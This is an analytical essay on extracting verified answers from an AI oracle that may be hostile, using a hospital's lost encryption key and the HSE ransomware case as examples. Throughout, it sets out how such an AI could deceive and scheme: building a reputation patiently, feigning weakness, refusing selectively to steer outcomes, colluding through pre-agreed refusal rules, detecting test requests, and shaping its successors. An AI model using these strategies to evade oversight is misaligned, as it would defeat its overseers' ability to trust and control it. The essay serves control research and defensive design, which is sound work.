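In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. A working key is a correct answer from a hostile party, and the victim can check it immediately by opening the files. Victims pay because they expect the key to work, so each working key makes future victims more likely to pay.

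*Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models this as a repeated game. In each period, the criminals attack a new victim, who knows how much her files are worth to her. The criminals don't know this and name a single price. The victim pays if the value of the files, multiplied by her estimate of the chance of getting them back, exceeds the ransom. The criminals then decide whether to return the files. Returning them costs c, because someone has to help victims with decryption and answer their questions.

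If victims don't distinguish between gangs, one gang's conduct hardly affects what the next victim believes, so it does best to keep the money and never return anything. At the other extreme, a single failure to return files makes every later victim refuse to pay. Withholding the files then saves c once but loses all future income. With a ransom r and a share q of victims who pay, returning the files is the better choice if

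δ > c / (q(r − c) + c)

where δ is how much the criminal values income one period later, relative to income now. Suppose the victims' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.01. The best ransom is 0.505, about half of the victims pay, and the threshold for δ is about 0.04. (Cartwright and Cartwright give 0.02 for this case, which doesn't match their general formula, but either figure is tiny.) Only an extremely impatient criminal would fail to supply the key.

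Between these extremes, they simulated 1,000 victims who judged the criminal by what happened to the last n people who paid. When the cost was low and the criminal was patient, profit rose steadily with the share of files returned. When the cost was 0.1 and the criminal discounted future profit by 10% per period, never returning files was usually more profitable, because the criminal could exploit victims before the news spread. This did not hold when victims looked only at the last two payers.

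The first extreme could also apply to AI. If people judge all AI systems together, a hostile one benefits from the others' good records and loses little of this shared reputation when it betrays someone.

Most ransomware victims now seem to recover their files, though not necessarily by paying. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026), a survey commissioned by a security vendor, covers 1,214 organisations whose files attackers had encrypted. Of these, 48% paid the ransom and got data back, and 66% used backups; some did both. Only 2% recovered nothing. The survey doesn't report how often a purchased key failed. In 2019, Cartwright and Cartwright cited evidence that victims who paid got their data back only about half the time.

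Payment rates are lower in sources that also count attacks without encryption. Among victims helped by the response company Coveware, the average share who paid fell from 77% to 24% over seven yearly figures, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a new record low in the second quarter of 2026. But the consultancy S-RM found an increase from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to Sim's *24% of Ransomware Victims End Up Paying Out*.

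Many gangs now also steal a copy of the files and demand money to delete it. The victim can't check a deletion the way they can check a key, because they can't know how many copies exist. Advisers often recommended paying LockBit, a large ransomware group, because it seemed to have a strong financial incentive to keep its word and rarely published data after a payment. When police took the group down in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware points out that nobody could verify the assumptions behind the advice.

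Victims seem to have learned from this kind of experience. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when attackers stole data without encrypting it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* follows one gang, CL0P, through three mass thefts from users of file-transfer software. Close to 20% of the victims paid in the first, an estimated 2.5% in the second, and none that Coveware recorded in the third.

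Ransomware victims who pay for a decryption key know the gang is hostile, but they trust it to supply the key because doing so is good for business. That reasoning is sound for keys, but it gave LockBit's victims much less reason to believe the gang would delete their stolen data, because it could break that promise without anyone noticing.

### What success shows to everyone else

A correct answer can also influence people who never use the AI. A system that can break ciphers or find security holes on request would be worth a lot of money. If many people learned that one existed, investors would probably invest more in even more capable systems, and not all of their builders would put them behind a gate. The verifier makes the demonstration more convincing because anyone with the archive and the fingerprint can repeat the check.

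Whether this serves the AI depends on its goals. It might gain from successors that share them and lose from ones that would replace it and pursue different goals. The effect of one answer also depends on what people already believe. The first break of a widely trusted cipher could change many investment plans, whereas the fiftieth recovered hospital archive would probably change none. The hospital can limit the effect by keeping its success quiet, but not by verifying the answers more strictly.

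An AI might instead want people to think it is weak. Bils and colleagues model a spy who has secret information about an opponent and leaves it unused for a while to appear ignorant, so that the opponent acts more openly. An AI could refuse requests for the same reason, and a poor record would then serve it better than a good one.

### How much a good record proves

It is fair to reply that a well-intentioned AI would also give correct answers, so a good record should count in the AI's favour. It does, but only to the extent that a hostile AI would have been less likely to produce the same record. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

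odds of good aims afterwards = odds before × P(record | good aims) / P(record | hostile aims)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a well-intentioned AI always answers correctly, a hostile AI answers correctly with a fixed probability each time, and the user initially estimates a 50% chance that the AI is well-intentioned. The table shows the user's estimate after an unbroken run of correct answers.

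| Chance that a hostile AI answers correctly | After 10 answers | After 100 answers | After 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 74% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 53% | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 52% | 73% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The upper rows describe a careless enemy that misbehaves at random. Sobel's enemy belongs in the last row while the stakes are low. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a thousand correct answers give no evidence about whether the AI is an enemy.

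A user doesn't know whether a hostile AI would be patient or impatient, so a record of correct answers usually gives some evidence of an AI's aims at first and then stops adding any. In a hypothetical group of 100 AIs, 60 have good aims, 20 are hostile and impatient, and 20 are hostile and patient. If the impatient ones all betray their users within the first hundred requests, the probability that an AI has good aims rises from 60% to 60/80, or 75%, once it gets through those requests. The next thousand small requests leave the probability at 75%, because all the remaining hostile AIs are patient enough to wait.

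Verification further weakens a record of correct answers as evidence of honesty. An answer that passes verification is correct whatever the AI wants, so it can't show that the AI would have been honest if a false answer could have passed. Only the pattern of refusals could distinguish an honest AI from a dishonest one, and that pattern is hard to interpret because an honest AI also sometimes fails to find an answer.

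Better evidence would come from cases where a hostile AI would often have cheated because it had something to gain and expected to get away with it. In the suspicious hospital example, the likelihood ratio was 1.5 because an enemy would have lied a third of the time. A stronger temptation would make honesty more informative, but if the temptation is real, giving in to it could harm the user. A staged temptation works only if the AI believes it is real, and models in Lynch and colleagues' experiments sometimes suspected a test.

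A record can still help predict what the AI will do under the same conditions, even when it proves little about the AI's aims. Sobel thought his theory justified long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because an adviser with a reputation to protect has a reason to stay reliable. The hospital can therefore expect more correct keys, even from an enemy, as long as no single request lets that enemy gain more by deceiving the hospital than its credibility is worth.

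## What "bounded downstream use" has to exclude

A hostile AI that wants to protect its reputation may supply correct keys for years, and each key will still have effects. The hospital therefore needs to use the keys in a way that can't do it much harm, whatever the AI wants and whichever requests it answers. Bounded downstream use is meant to provide this. The term has no standard definition, and the one below is this reference's own.

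Before sending the first request, the user writes down every question they will ask and what they will do after each answer and each refusal. Let r stand for a refusal pattern, the record of which requests the AI answered and which it refused. L(r) is the loss if the AI produces that pattern and the user follows the plan, and L₀ is the loss if the user never asks at all. The use is bounded if

L(r) ≤ L₀ + B for every refusal pattern r

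where B is an amount that the user has stated in advance and can afford to lose. Losses don't have to be in money, and they include harm to outsiders. The informants in the diplomatic cables never used the passphrase, but they were the people it put most at risk.

The inequality has to hold for any contents that the user can't rule out, because the loss often depends on facts that the AI knows and the user doesn't. Suppose an archive is equally likely to save the hospital £10,000 or to cost it £10,000. Neither an answer nor a refusal changes the hospital's finances on average, so a test based on averages would pass this use even with B set to zero. But an AI that has read the archive can supply the key only in the costly case, and the hospital then loses £5,000 on average. Averages are safe only for events that the AI can't foresee, such as a coin toss after the gate has closed.

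The plan also has to be one the user would really follow. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* points out that it is easy to commit to a response in advance when there are only two possible outcomes and the owner is happy and able to follow through on either. If the hospital plans to do without the records after a refusal, but the director would insist on asking again, the test has to assume that the director will ask again.

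### Why every pattern counts

*Contest*, a call for good questions to put to an oracle, describes a "low bandwidth" design in which the oracle has to pick its answer from a fairly short list. This limits the room for manipulation. With a strict gate and a unique answer, the list has only two entries, the key and the notice of refusal. But even a short list can include an answer that would lead to disaster, so the user has to check every entry.

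Checking only the likely patterns isn't enough. Suppose the hospital sends ten requests, and one of the 1,024 possible patterns would cost it £1 million while the others are harmless. If the patterns occurred at random, the average loss would be just under £1,000, which the hospital might accept as it accepts the risk of a burst pipe. But a hostile AI that can find all ten keys can produce the expensive pattern every time. If it can't find some of the keys, it can't produce certain patterns, but the hospital doesn't know which. Nor can the hospital leave out patterns it thinks an AI wouldn't choose, because it doesn't know the AI's aims.

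Checking every pattern soon becomes impractical, since thirty requests have more than a billion. The worst case is easier to find if a refusal leaves everything as it would have been without the request, and if the effects of different answers add together. Let dᵢ be the extra loss from answer i, which is negative if the answer is beneficial. Then L(r) − L₀ is the sum of dᵢ over the answered requests. A hostile AI maximizes this sum by answering the requests with a positive dᵢ and refusing the rest, so the worst case is the sum of the positive dᵢ.

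For example, suppose three archives would save the hospital £50,000, £30,000 and £20,000, and two others would cost it £4,000 and £6,000. If the AI answers everything, the hospital gains £90,000. In the worst case, the AI answers only for the two archives that cost money, and the hospital loses £10,000. The hospital can find this figure by checking five numbers instead of 32 patterns. It also has to divide its tolerance, B, among its requests. If B is £10,000 and there are 1,000 requests, each answer may do no more than £10 of harm on average.

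In practice a refusal usually causes some loss. For example, staff may have spent a day waiting for a key when they could have been rebuilding records from paper. Each request then adds to the worst-case loss the larger of the loss from an answer and the loss from a refusal. If every refusal in the example costs £1,000, the worst-case loss rises from £10,000 to £13,000.

### Where the question and the archive come from

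The exclusions come from the ways the inequality can fail, or the user can wrongly believe that it holds. The inequality covers every refusal pattern, but only for the questions on the user's list. An AI that helped write the list could have filled it with questions whose harmful effects the user will overlook. A bounded use therefore excludes questions that the AI proposed or influenced. One practical test is whether the hospital would ask the question if the AI had never existed. A dated note from the week the staff lost the key would be good evidence that it would. If the AI has spent years writing the hospital's inventories and reports, few questions will pass this test.

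Bounded downstream use also has to exclude ciphertext of unknown authorship, because whoever wrote the text decided what the staff will read. Even an archive with a known author may have been altered since. *On Committing Authenticated-Encryption* (Chan and Rogaway, 2022) describes an attack on AES-GCM, a widely used encryption scheme for which others had already built files that open under two keys. The attacker starts with a ciphertext that someone else made honestly, under a key the attacker doesn't know, and makes it open under a second key as well. The attacker changes only the unencrypted data that goes with the ciphertext, such as a label or a date, so that the scheme's built-in check also passes for the second key.

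Decrypting with the second key will normally produce gibberish. But the attacker can choose that key freely, and 128 bits are enough for 16 letters. If the hospital's verifier tested only whether the archive opened, an AI with an ally at the storage company could send a 16-letter message in place of the key. Chan and Rogaway prove that ordinary authenticated encryption prevents one ciphertext from decrypting under two keys when the attacker knows neither key and can't influence them, but an AI that can recover keys doesn't meet those conditions.

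For this reason, a bounded use excludes reading or running the contents without an independent check. *What Syntax Cannot See* (2026) describes a checksum as adding a rule that only the text from the intended key should satisfy. With an untrusted AI, it also matters who supplied the rule. A checksum stored inside the archive comes from whoever made the archive, so it would validate either a real backup or a text written by the AI's ally. The hospital's fingerprint is independent because the staff computed it from the original file and stored it elsewhere.

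A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the programs in the archive are safe to run, since the original may already have contained malware. During a large attack on Ireland's health service, the country's National Cyber Security Centre similarly told organisations to make sure their backups were free of malware before restoring them (NCSC, 2021). A bounded plan either includes such a check or runs none of the programs.

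### What else the key can reach

A bounded use excludes keys that also open or sign something else, because the verifier tests a key on only one archive and the loss may come from using it elsewhere. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, says that a key should generally have only one purpose, partly to limit the damage if it leaks. Someone who obtains an encryption key can use it to encrypt false information as well as to read the files it protects.

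For stored data, NIST suggests limiting each key to something like a single file or disk sector. A hospital that did this can work out what a key exposes by looking at one file, but if it used one key for twenty annual backups, it has to count all twenty. NIST also recommends keeping an inventory of all keys and their locations. Without an inventory, the hospital is relying on somebody's memory of what the key opens, and the Storm-0558 intrusion showed that even the company that issued a key can be wrong about what it opens.

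Bounded downstream use also has to exclude copies of the ciphertext held by others and any sharing of the answer. These do harm only in combination, as they did with the diplomatic cables, so in principle it would be enough to exclude one. But a hospital can seldom be certain that no copy exists, or that none of its staff will ever write the key down, so it is safer to exclude both. NIST likewise recommends that people never see keys in readable form and that users destroy keys they no longer need.

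An AI that has found the key can read the archive even if it then refuses to answer. The hospital should therefore count the harm from the AI knowing the contents under every refusal pattern, including when it answers nothing.

### What must not depend on the result

The plan must not let the next request depend on whether, or when, an earlier one was refused. The hospital that ended up with its least favourite theatre schedule had broken this rule. In principle, a plan with branches could still be bounded if every branch led to an acceptable outcome. But for ten requests, the hospital might have to check all 1,023 possible questions instead of the ten on a fixed list.

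A bounded use also can't give the AI wider permissions for answering correctly. If the AI gets access to the live patient system for its fiftieth correct key, the loss from that answer includes anything the AI might do there, and no fingerprint limits that. A bounded use can't let the answers shape the AI's successors either. If a developer trains its next model on the AI's keys, or chooses between two models by counting their accepted answers, the AI can influence a system that may one day work without a gate. With 100 requests, it could choose among 2^100 possible training sets, all made up of correct answers.

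Finally, answers that are harmless individually may be harmful together. One research archive might list HIV test results by patient number, and another might list the name behind each number. Each is fairly harmless without the other, so the sum of their separate effects is near zero. An AI that wanted to expose the patients would answer these two requests and could refuse the rest. With ten archives, there are 45 pairs to check, or 1,013 combinations if larger groups are included. The archives also have to be harmless when combined with what the staff or the public already know. If the list of names is already public, the test results alone would expose the patients.

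### A health service with a key from its attackers

In May 2021 the Irish health service, the HSE, had to decide how to use a correct key from a hostile source. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, describes what happened. On 18 March a member of staff opened an infected spreadsheet. The attackers spent eight weeks inside the network and stole data, and on 14 May they encrypted systems across the country. They demanded $20 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and the government refused to pay. On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a free decryption program anyway.

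The Irish Times' *HSE cyberattack* reports that officials found the attackers' program genuine but "flawed" and "buggy", and that there were fears of hidden backdoors. These fears concerned the program more than the key, because only one key would open the files, while the attackers could have put almost anything into the program. The HSE's contractors checked that the program worked, studied how it worked and built a more stable version of their own. Emsisoft, a New Zealand company, offered a tool that extracted the key and used it in the company's own software. Both approaches kept the key and replaced the attackers' program.

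The HSE also required every system to meet certain conditions before rejoining the network. It had decrypted 47% of its servers a month after the attack and all of them after three months. PwC thought recovery would, very likely, have taken considerably longer without the key. Without the key, the HSE would probably also have lost a lot of data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally.

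The attackers had given away the decryption key, but they still had the stolen data and were threatening to publish it. In The Irish Times' *Government insists ‘no ransom will be paid’ after getting HSE decryption tool*, some security professionals suggested that the gang released the key to defuse a situation that was attracting too much attention. But sources for the same article saw the free key as a strong sign that the gang was about to publish most or all of the data.

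The HSE didn't need to settle this before using the key. The attackers could already read the stolen data before they encrypted anything, so decrypting the HSE's servers gave them nothing new. The exclusion for copies held by others applies to copies that the key would open, and the definition compares the loss with what would have happened anyway. By this standard, the HSE's use of the key was close to bounded, even though the key came from an openly hostile source and the theft itself did lasting harm.

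### Testing the hospital's request

The hospital that lost its 128-bit key can apply the same test before it asks. Suppose its staff made the archive three years before the AI existed and wrote the fingerprint in a paper log. The hospital will give the AI one copy of the archive, and the only other copy is on a disk in the hospital's safe. The key has no use except to decrypt the archive. The hospital asks because it needs the records, and it sends no other requests.

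If the key arrives, the staff will open the archive on a computer with no network connection and check the fingerprint. They will copy out the patient records, run none of the programs and destroy the key. If the gate reports a refusal, they won't ask again and will rebuild the most important records from paper for £500,000, as they would if there were no AI. The AI's permissions stay the same in either case. Sending the request costs £1,000 in staff time.

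A refusal therefore costs the hospital £1,000 more than never asking. An answer will probably save it most of the £500,000. In the worst case the staff can think of, the records are too old to be useful and one of them reveals a mistake for which the hospital owes a patient £200,000. The extra loss is then £201,000. If the hospital has set B at £250,000, the use passes.

The AI still has its one bit of choice and might gain from it, for example if revealing the old mistake serves its goals. The test limits only the hospital's loss, so the AI's gain could be large even if the hospital loses nothing.

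The table shows what happens when the hospital drops one condition and keeps the others. The figures are again only illustrations.

| Condition dropped | What the AI gains | Hospital's worst extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| The archive is older than the AI | It drafted 800 of the 40,000 records, so the staff will read up to 800,000 characters of its writing as old notes | No limit that the hospital can calculate |
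| The contents match a stored fingerprint | Almost nothing if the archive is untouched; possibly a second key that passes if someone has altered it | £201,000 if the disk never left the safe |
| Nobody else has a copy | A former contractor has one, and the AI may foresee that the key will leak to them | About £4.2 million, at £100 for each exposed patient |
| The key has no other use | The key also approves software updates for infusion pumps, so a leak would let a stranger control them | Patients' lives |
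| A refusal leads to nothing new | After a refusal the hospital would hire a firm that gives the AI access to live records, so the AI gains by refusing | No limit that the hospital can calculate |
| Success changes nothing for the AI | After a correct key the hospital would give it that access directly | No limit that the hospital can calculate |

Dropping the fingerprint makes the least difference, because the other conditions partly make up for its absence. With an untouched archive of this size, practically no wrong key would produce readable records. But the hospital knows the archive is untouched only because the disk has stayed in the safe. If the disk had spent five years in a warehouse, only the fingerprint could prove that the staff were reading what their colleagues wrote.

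The contractor's copy shows why averages can mislead. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will leak the key. The average loss is then £200,000, which looks affordable. But the AI may have a much better idea of whether the staff will be careless, and it can choose to answer only if they will. In that case only careless staff receive a key, and every key leads to a loss of £4 million.

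The condition on refusals covers the danger that people are least likely to check for. A hospital that studied only what the key might do would find nothing wrong, because the archive is harmless. The loss comes from the contract the hospital signs when it doesn't get the key.

### Effects that nobody foresaw

One objection is that nobody can show the list of exclusions is complete. It contains only the failures people have thought of, and a far more capable AI may know of others. The £201,000 in the example is the worst case the staff could imagine, and the actual worst case may be much larger.

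The objection is correct, and a longer list wouldn't remove it. But the hospital can compare the request with recovering the file by ordinary means, such as a member of staff finding the key on a note in a drawer. If the hospital would have used that key without much worry, it already accepts whatever unforeseen effects the key may have. The AI can't make unforeseen harm from the key more likely, because such harm occurs only if the archive is harmful and the AI answers, and the probability of both can't exceed the probability that the archive is harmful.

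But the AI can take away the benefits. Suppose one backup in 1,000 has an unforeseen effect that costs the hospital £10 million, while each of the others saves it £100,000. A hospital that finds its key in a drawer gains £89,900 on average. If a hostile AI knows which backup is harmful and supplies only that key, the hospital loses £10,000 per request on average. Disasters are no more frequent than before, but the hospital no longer gets the savings that outweighed them. The comparison with the drawer therefore limits how much harm the hospital should expect, and doesn't show that asking the AI is worthwhile.

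Even as a limit on harm, the comparison fails in some cases. If the AI influenced the question or the archive, the chance of a harmful archive may be far higher than one in 1,000. The comparison also fails when there is no ordinary route to the answer. The staff might have found their own key on a note in a drawer, but they could not have found the key to a stranger's archive or a bank's payment system that way, and nobody has ever accepted the effects of having such a key. A note also reveals nothing about the cipher, whereas a key that an AI worked out may show that other people's files are at risk.

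The expected number of disasters also depends on how many keys are used. A hospital might find a note like this once in ten years, so if one key in 1,000 led to disaster, it would have one disaster every 10,000 years on average. At the same rate, an AI that recovered 10,000 archives a year for hospitals everywhere would cause about ten disasters a year. People are comfortable using a key from a drawer because they are used to such keys being rare.

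### Effects that last for years

The other objection is that a recovered file changes what the hospital does for as long as it exists. Doctors avoid a drug, a patient who would have died lives, and the hospital spends £500,000 on something other than rebuilding its records. Each change leads to more, and nobody can put a limit on them. Strictly speaking, then, no use of the key is bounded.

This is true, and it applies to nearly everything else a hospital does. In practice, the tolerance B can cover only the effects that people can trace, over a period they should state, such as ten years. For later effects, the drawer example is useful again. Ordinary luck could have left the hospital with its old records or without them. Nobody would burn the note because of what might follow in thirty years, since they have no reason to expect those effects to be bad rather than good.

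The AI may have a reason, though, and it can answer only when it expects the distant effects to suit it. How much this matters depends on how well it forecasts them. Suppose each key's long-run effect on the hospital is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose the AI wants the opposite of what the hospital wants, and its forecasts have a correlation of only 0.01 with the actual effects. By choosing when to answer, it harms the hospital by an average of about 0.004σ per request. For a single backup, this is negligible compared with the ordinary uncertainty of σ.

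Over many requests the small losses add up, while good and bad luck partly cancel. After 10,000 requests the hospital has lost about 40σ to the AI's choices, compared with typical chance variation of about 71σ. The AI's influence overtakes chance after roughly 31,000 requests, or far fewer if the AI can forecast well. With perfect foresight, the AI makes the hospital lose 0.4σ on a single request, and σ may be enormous if the archive will determine something like whether a country hands its hospitals over to an AI. The comparison with a note in a drawer is therefore a good answer for one old backup, but a poor one for a service that opens thousands of archives or for a single high-stakes file.

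## Methods that limit the AI's choice or its interest in the outcome

A service that opens thousands of archives can lose more to the AI's choices than to bad luck. Some methods reduce that loss by taking away the AI's options or information, so they work whatever the AI wants. Others rely on the AI having particular aims, or none, which is a strong assumption when its aims are unknown.

### A fixed list with one reporting time

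The simplest method is to write down every question before sending any, and to report all the results together. Suppose the hospital wants to open ten archives. It submits all ten requests on Monday, and at noon on Friday the gate releases the keys that passed and refusal notices for the rest. Nobody may add or repeat a question. The AI then can't steer the staff towards a different question or choose the day a key arrives. It also has to settle all ten results before it sees how anyone reacts.

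The AI can still choose among 2^10 patterns of answers and refusals, so the staff also have to decide in advance what they will do with the results. In the theatre example, asking for designs A, B and C on the same day achieves nothing if the staff then build the best design they receive, because the AI can still refuse A and B and supply C. If they commit beforehand to building A when its key arrives and keeping their present schedule otherwise, the AI can choose only between those two outcomes.

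A stricter gate could release either all ten keys or none, which cuts the AI's choice from ten bits to one. In the earlier model, where each answer is worth a standard normal amount to the AI, its average gain falls from 4.0 standard deviations to about 1.3, because it can no longer withhold the answers it dislikes and supply the others. But if the AI honestly fails to find even one key, the hospital gets none. If the AI has a 90% chance of finding each key, the hospital gets all ten only 35% of the time.

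A fixed list also rules out searches in which each answer determines the next question. The proof search in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* finds the length of the shortest proof, up to a trillion digits, with about 40 questions by repeatedly halving the range. A list written in advance would need about a trillion questions, because each pair of consecutive lengths needs its own. For example, only the question "is there a proof of at most 500 digits?" can separate a shortest proof of 500 digits from one of 501. The hospital avoids this problem because it already knows which archives it wants to open.

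### Disguising the request

An AI can refuse the requests whose effects it dislikes only if it can identify them. In *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian (1989) asked when someone can use another party's computing power without revealing the question. They call a problem encryptable if the user can disguise the real question, get the answer to the disguised one, and work out the real answer from it, while the other party can't recover the real question.

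Discrete logarithms are a good example. Dividing the powers of 5 by 23 leaves remainders that run through every number from 1 to 22 before repeating, so each of these numbers has exactly one exponent between 0 and 21, called its discrete logarithm. Calculating the remainder from the exponent is easy, but finding the exponent from the remainder is very hard when the numbers have hundreds of digits. In the El Gamal encryption system, a user's private key is the discrete logarithm of a number that the user publishes.

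Suppose the hospital has lost such a key, and its public number is 8. It needs the x for which 5^x leaves a remainder of 8. It can get the answer without showing the AI the number 8:

1. The hospital picks a random number r from 0 to 21, say 9, and calculates that 5^9 leaves a remainder of 11.
2. It multiplies 8 by 11 to get 88, which leaves a remainder of 19.
3. It asks the AI for the discrete logarithm of 19. The AI replies with 15, and the gate checks that 5^15 does leave 19.
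4. The hospital subtracts 9 from 15 and gets 6. This is correct, because 5^6 is 15,625, or 679 × 23 + 8.

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the hospital adds 22.

For each of the 22 possible secret keys, exactly one value of r turns the question into "find the logarithm of 19". The AI therefore receives the number 19 with probability 1/22 whoever's key is at stake, so the number reveals nothing about whose key it is, however much computing power the AI has. If the AI refuses to answer for half of the 22 remainders, everyone who uses 5 and 23 has the same 50% chance of a refusal. Its forecast of an answer's effect is no longer correlated with the actual effect, so its average gain from choosing among these users falls to zero.

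The hospital can also put several disguised versions of the same question on one list, each with its own random r. The AI can't tell that they concern the same key. If it refuses half of all remainders, all ten of ten versions will fail in only one list out of 1,024 on average. To deny the hospital its key, the AI must therefore refuse nearly everyone.

The disguise hides only the number. If the hospital is the only customer that sends requests on Mondays, the AI can still recognise the hospital's requests by the day.

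### What a disguise can't hide

Many systems don't let users share the same starting numbers. In RSA, another widely used system, each user publishes a modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. To ask for an RSA key, the hospital has to send the modulus it wants factored, and that modulus identifies its owner. Multiplying it by an extra prime doesn't hide the owner, because an AI that can factor the product will find all three primes and can check which two make up a known modulus.

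An encrypted message can reveal whose modulus was used to encrypt it. *Key-Privacy in Public-Key Encryption* (Bellare, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2001) describes a simple attack that works because an RSA ciphertext is always smaller than the modulus. If one user's modulus is 60% of the size of another's, about 40% of the ciphertexts made with the larger modulus are too big to have come from the smaller one. An eavesdropper who guesses "larger" for those and "smaller" for the rest will be right about 70% of the time if both users receive equally many messages.

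Bellare and colleagues also discuss remedies, such as repeating the encryption with fresh randomness until the result falls below a limit shared by all users. Repeating it takes about twice the work. This hides which modulus produced a ciphertext, but it can't help someone who needs the modulus factored.

RSA allows a partial disguise if the hospital wants only one message decrypted. Suppose the modulus is 33, and encrypting a message means cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. The hospital has the ciphertext 26. It picks the random number 4, whose cube leaves a remainder of 31, then multiplies 26 by 31 and gets a remainder of 14. It asks the AI for the number whose cube leaves 14. The AI replies with 20, and the hospital divides by 4 to get the message, 5. The AI doesn't learn which message the hospital wanted to read, but it can still tell from the modulus whose message it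 was.

The hospital's original 128-bit key is harder to disguise. If the staff used AES, the standard cipher for stored files, they would need a predictable relationship between the problem for one key and the problem for another to disguise it. The older Data Encryption Standard has a slight relationship of this kind, because flipping every bit of the key and the message flips every bit of the ciphertext, but that hides a key only among two possibilities. AES has no known equivalent that would hide a key.

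But the hospital can send less if every backup from the same software begins with the same 32 bytes. The staff can give the AI those bytes, the matching 32 bytes of ciphertext and any public settings the cipher needs, and keep the rest of the archive. The 32 bytes are 256 bits, as long as the fingerprint, so by the same count the answer is still unique. The AI can find the key from this, but it can't read the 40,000 records if it has never received them. An AI that already has a copy of the archive would recognise the fragment, however, so this method limits what the AI learns but doesn't make the request anonymous.

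There is evidence that no perfect disguise exists for another large class of problems, those that are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in that class. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) summarises Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian's main result as showing that a user with limited computing power can't get the value of an NP-hard function from one oracle while hiding everything about the question except its size, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* gives the exact condition as a collapse at the third level.

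The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems into levels, and most researchers believe that each level contains harder problems than the one below. At the lowest level, the question is whether something exists, such as a route shorter than 100 kilometres. At the next, it is whether there is a move that wins against every reply. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every", in alternation. A collapse at the third level would mean that the levels above it contain no harder problems. The result is therefore strong evidence rather than a proof. It doesn't rule out disguises that hide most of a question but not all of it, and it doesn't conflict with the discrete-logarithm example, because nobody has shown that discrete logarithms are NP-hard.

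*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* proposes an imperfect way to disguise a question as a graph problem. The user turns the question into a pair of networks, randomly renames the points, and asks the AI to match the points of one network with those of the other. The essay calls this matching problem complete for its class, meaning that every other problem with easily checked answers can be turned into it. That is true of finding one network inside a larger one, but it isn't known to be true of matching two whole networks.

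Renaming the points doesn't change the shape of the question, and the essay describes how an AI could exploit this. The AI notices that many of the questions it receives contain the same large piece, which is an encoding of Wikipedia. It decodes the piece, finds an article about itself that mentions a common test problem, and waits for a question of that shape. It can then work out how the user renamed the points and choose a harmful solution. The author had no idea how likely this was.

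### Splitting a question among several AIs

A user can hide a question from AIs by using several that can't communicate with each other. According to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, Beaver and Feigenbaum showed that a user can hide any n-bit question from n + 1 separate oracles, so that no single oracle learns anything except the question's length.

For example, suppose the hospital wants to know whether two secret bits are both 1, which it can learn from their product. In this case, both bits are 1. The hospital picks two random numbers from 0 to 4, say 2 and 4. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5. The hospital adds the random numbers to its bits once for the first AI, twice for the second and three times for the third. The AIs receive (3, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 3), and each multiplies its two numbers, giving 0, 0 and 1. These results lie on a quadratic curve whose value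 at zero is the answer, which the hospital calculates as 3 × 0 − 3 × 0 + 1 = 1.

Each AI sees two random numbers, so even copies that can predict each other's reasoning can't work out the secret bits without exchanging messages. They can still refuse selectively if they agree on a rule beforehand. Suppose the first AI answers only when its first number is 3, the second only when it is 0 and the third only when it is 2. All three will answer one time in five if the hospital's first bit is 1, but they will never all answer if it is 0. The hospital's success therefore depends on the secret even though none of the AIs knows it. To do this, the copies must refuse most requests, which users would probably notice. The single-AI disguise for discrete logarithms doesn't have this weakness, because its versions use independent random numbers.

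Splitting also makes the AIs' work harder. For a general question, each AI has to compute a sum with one term for every possible input, so a 128-bit question would require adding 2^128 terms unless the AI finds a shortcut.

### Requests with known answers

Users can also mix in requests whose answers they already know, and see whether the AI refuses any. These are easy to make for discrete logarithms. The hospital picks 15, calculates that 5^15 leaves a remainder of 19, and asks for the logarithm of 19, which looks exactly like a disguised real request.

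If a share d of the requests is of this kind and the AI can't tell them apart, each refusal has a chance of 1 − d of falling on a real request. The chance that k refusals avoid all the known ones is about

(1 − d)^k

With 10% known answers, an AI that refuses ten requests has about a 35% chance of going undetected, and one that refuses 44 has about a 1% chance. If half the answers are known, seven refusals are enough to bring the chance below 1%. The formula slightly overestimates this chance for a list of fixed length, because each refusal uses up one of the real requests. With 1,000 requests, 100 of them known, the chance after ten refusals is 34.7% instead of 34.9%.

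When the AI refuses a request whose answer is already known, an answer existed, but the AI may have been unable to find it. With disguised discrete logarithms, every question is equally hard on average, so an AI that answers most of them could probably have answered the rest. With encrypted archives, the staff would have to create the test keys in the same way as the lost ones. Otherwise the AI might fail to find a test key only because today's staff choose stronger keys than their predecessors did.

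An AI that needs only one refusal is much harder to catch, which was also the weakness of the 1% rule. If one archive in 1,000 holds evidence that would lead the hospital to switch the AI off, and 10% of such archives are tests, the AI can refuse it and go undetected 90% of the time. To catch the AI 90% of the time, the hospital would need nine test archives for each real one, all containing equally damaging false evidence. Adding old invoices with known keys would raise d but not the chance of catching the AI, because it has no reason to refuse invoices.

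Users can catch a refusal whatever the AI wants, but whether the threat of being caught prevents one depends on the AI's goals. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an AI that may share its users' aims or oppose them. The users give it several tests and then decide whether to deploy it on a real task. They reset its memory each time, so it can't tell a test from the real task and has to behave well with the same probability in both.

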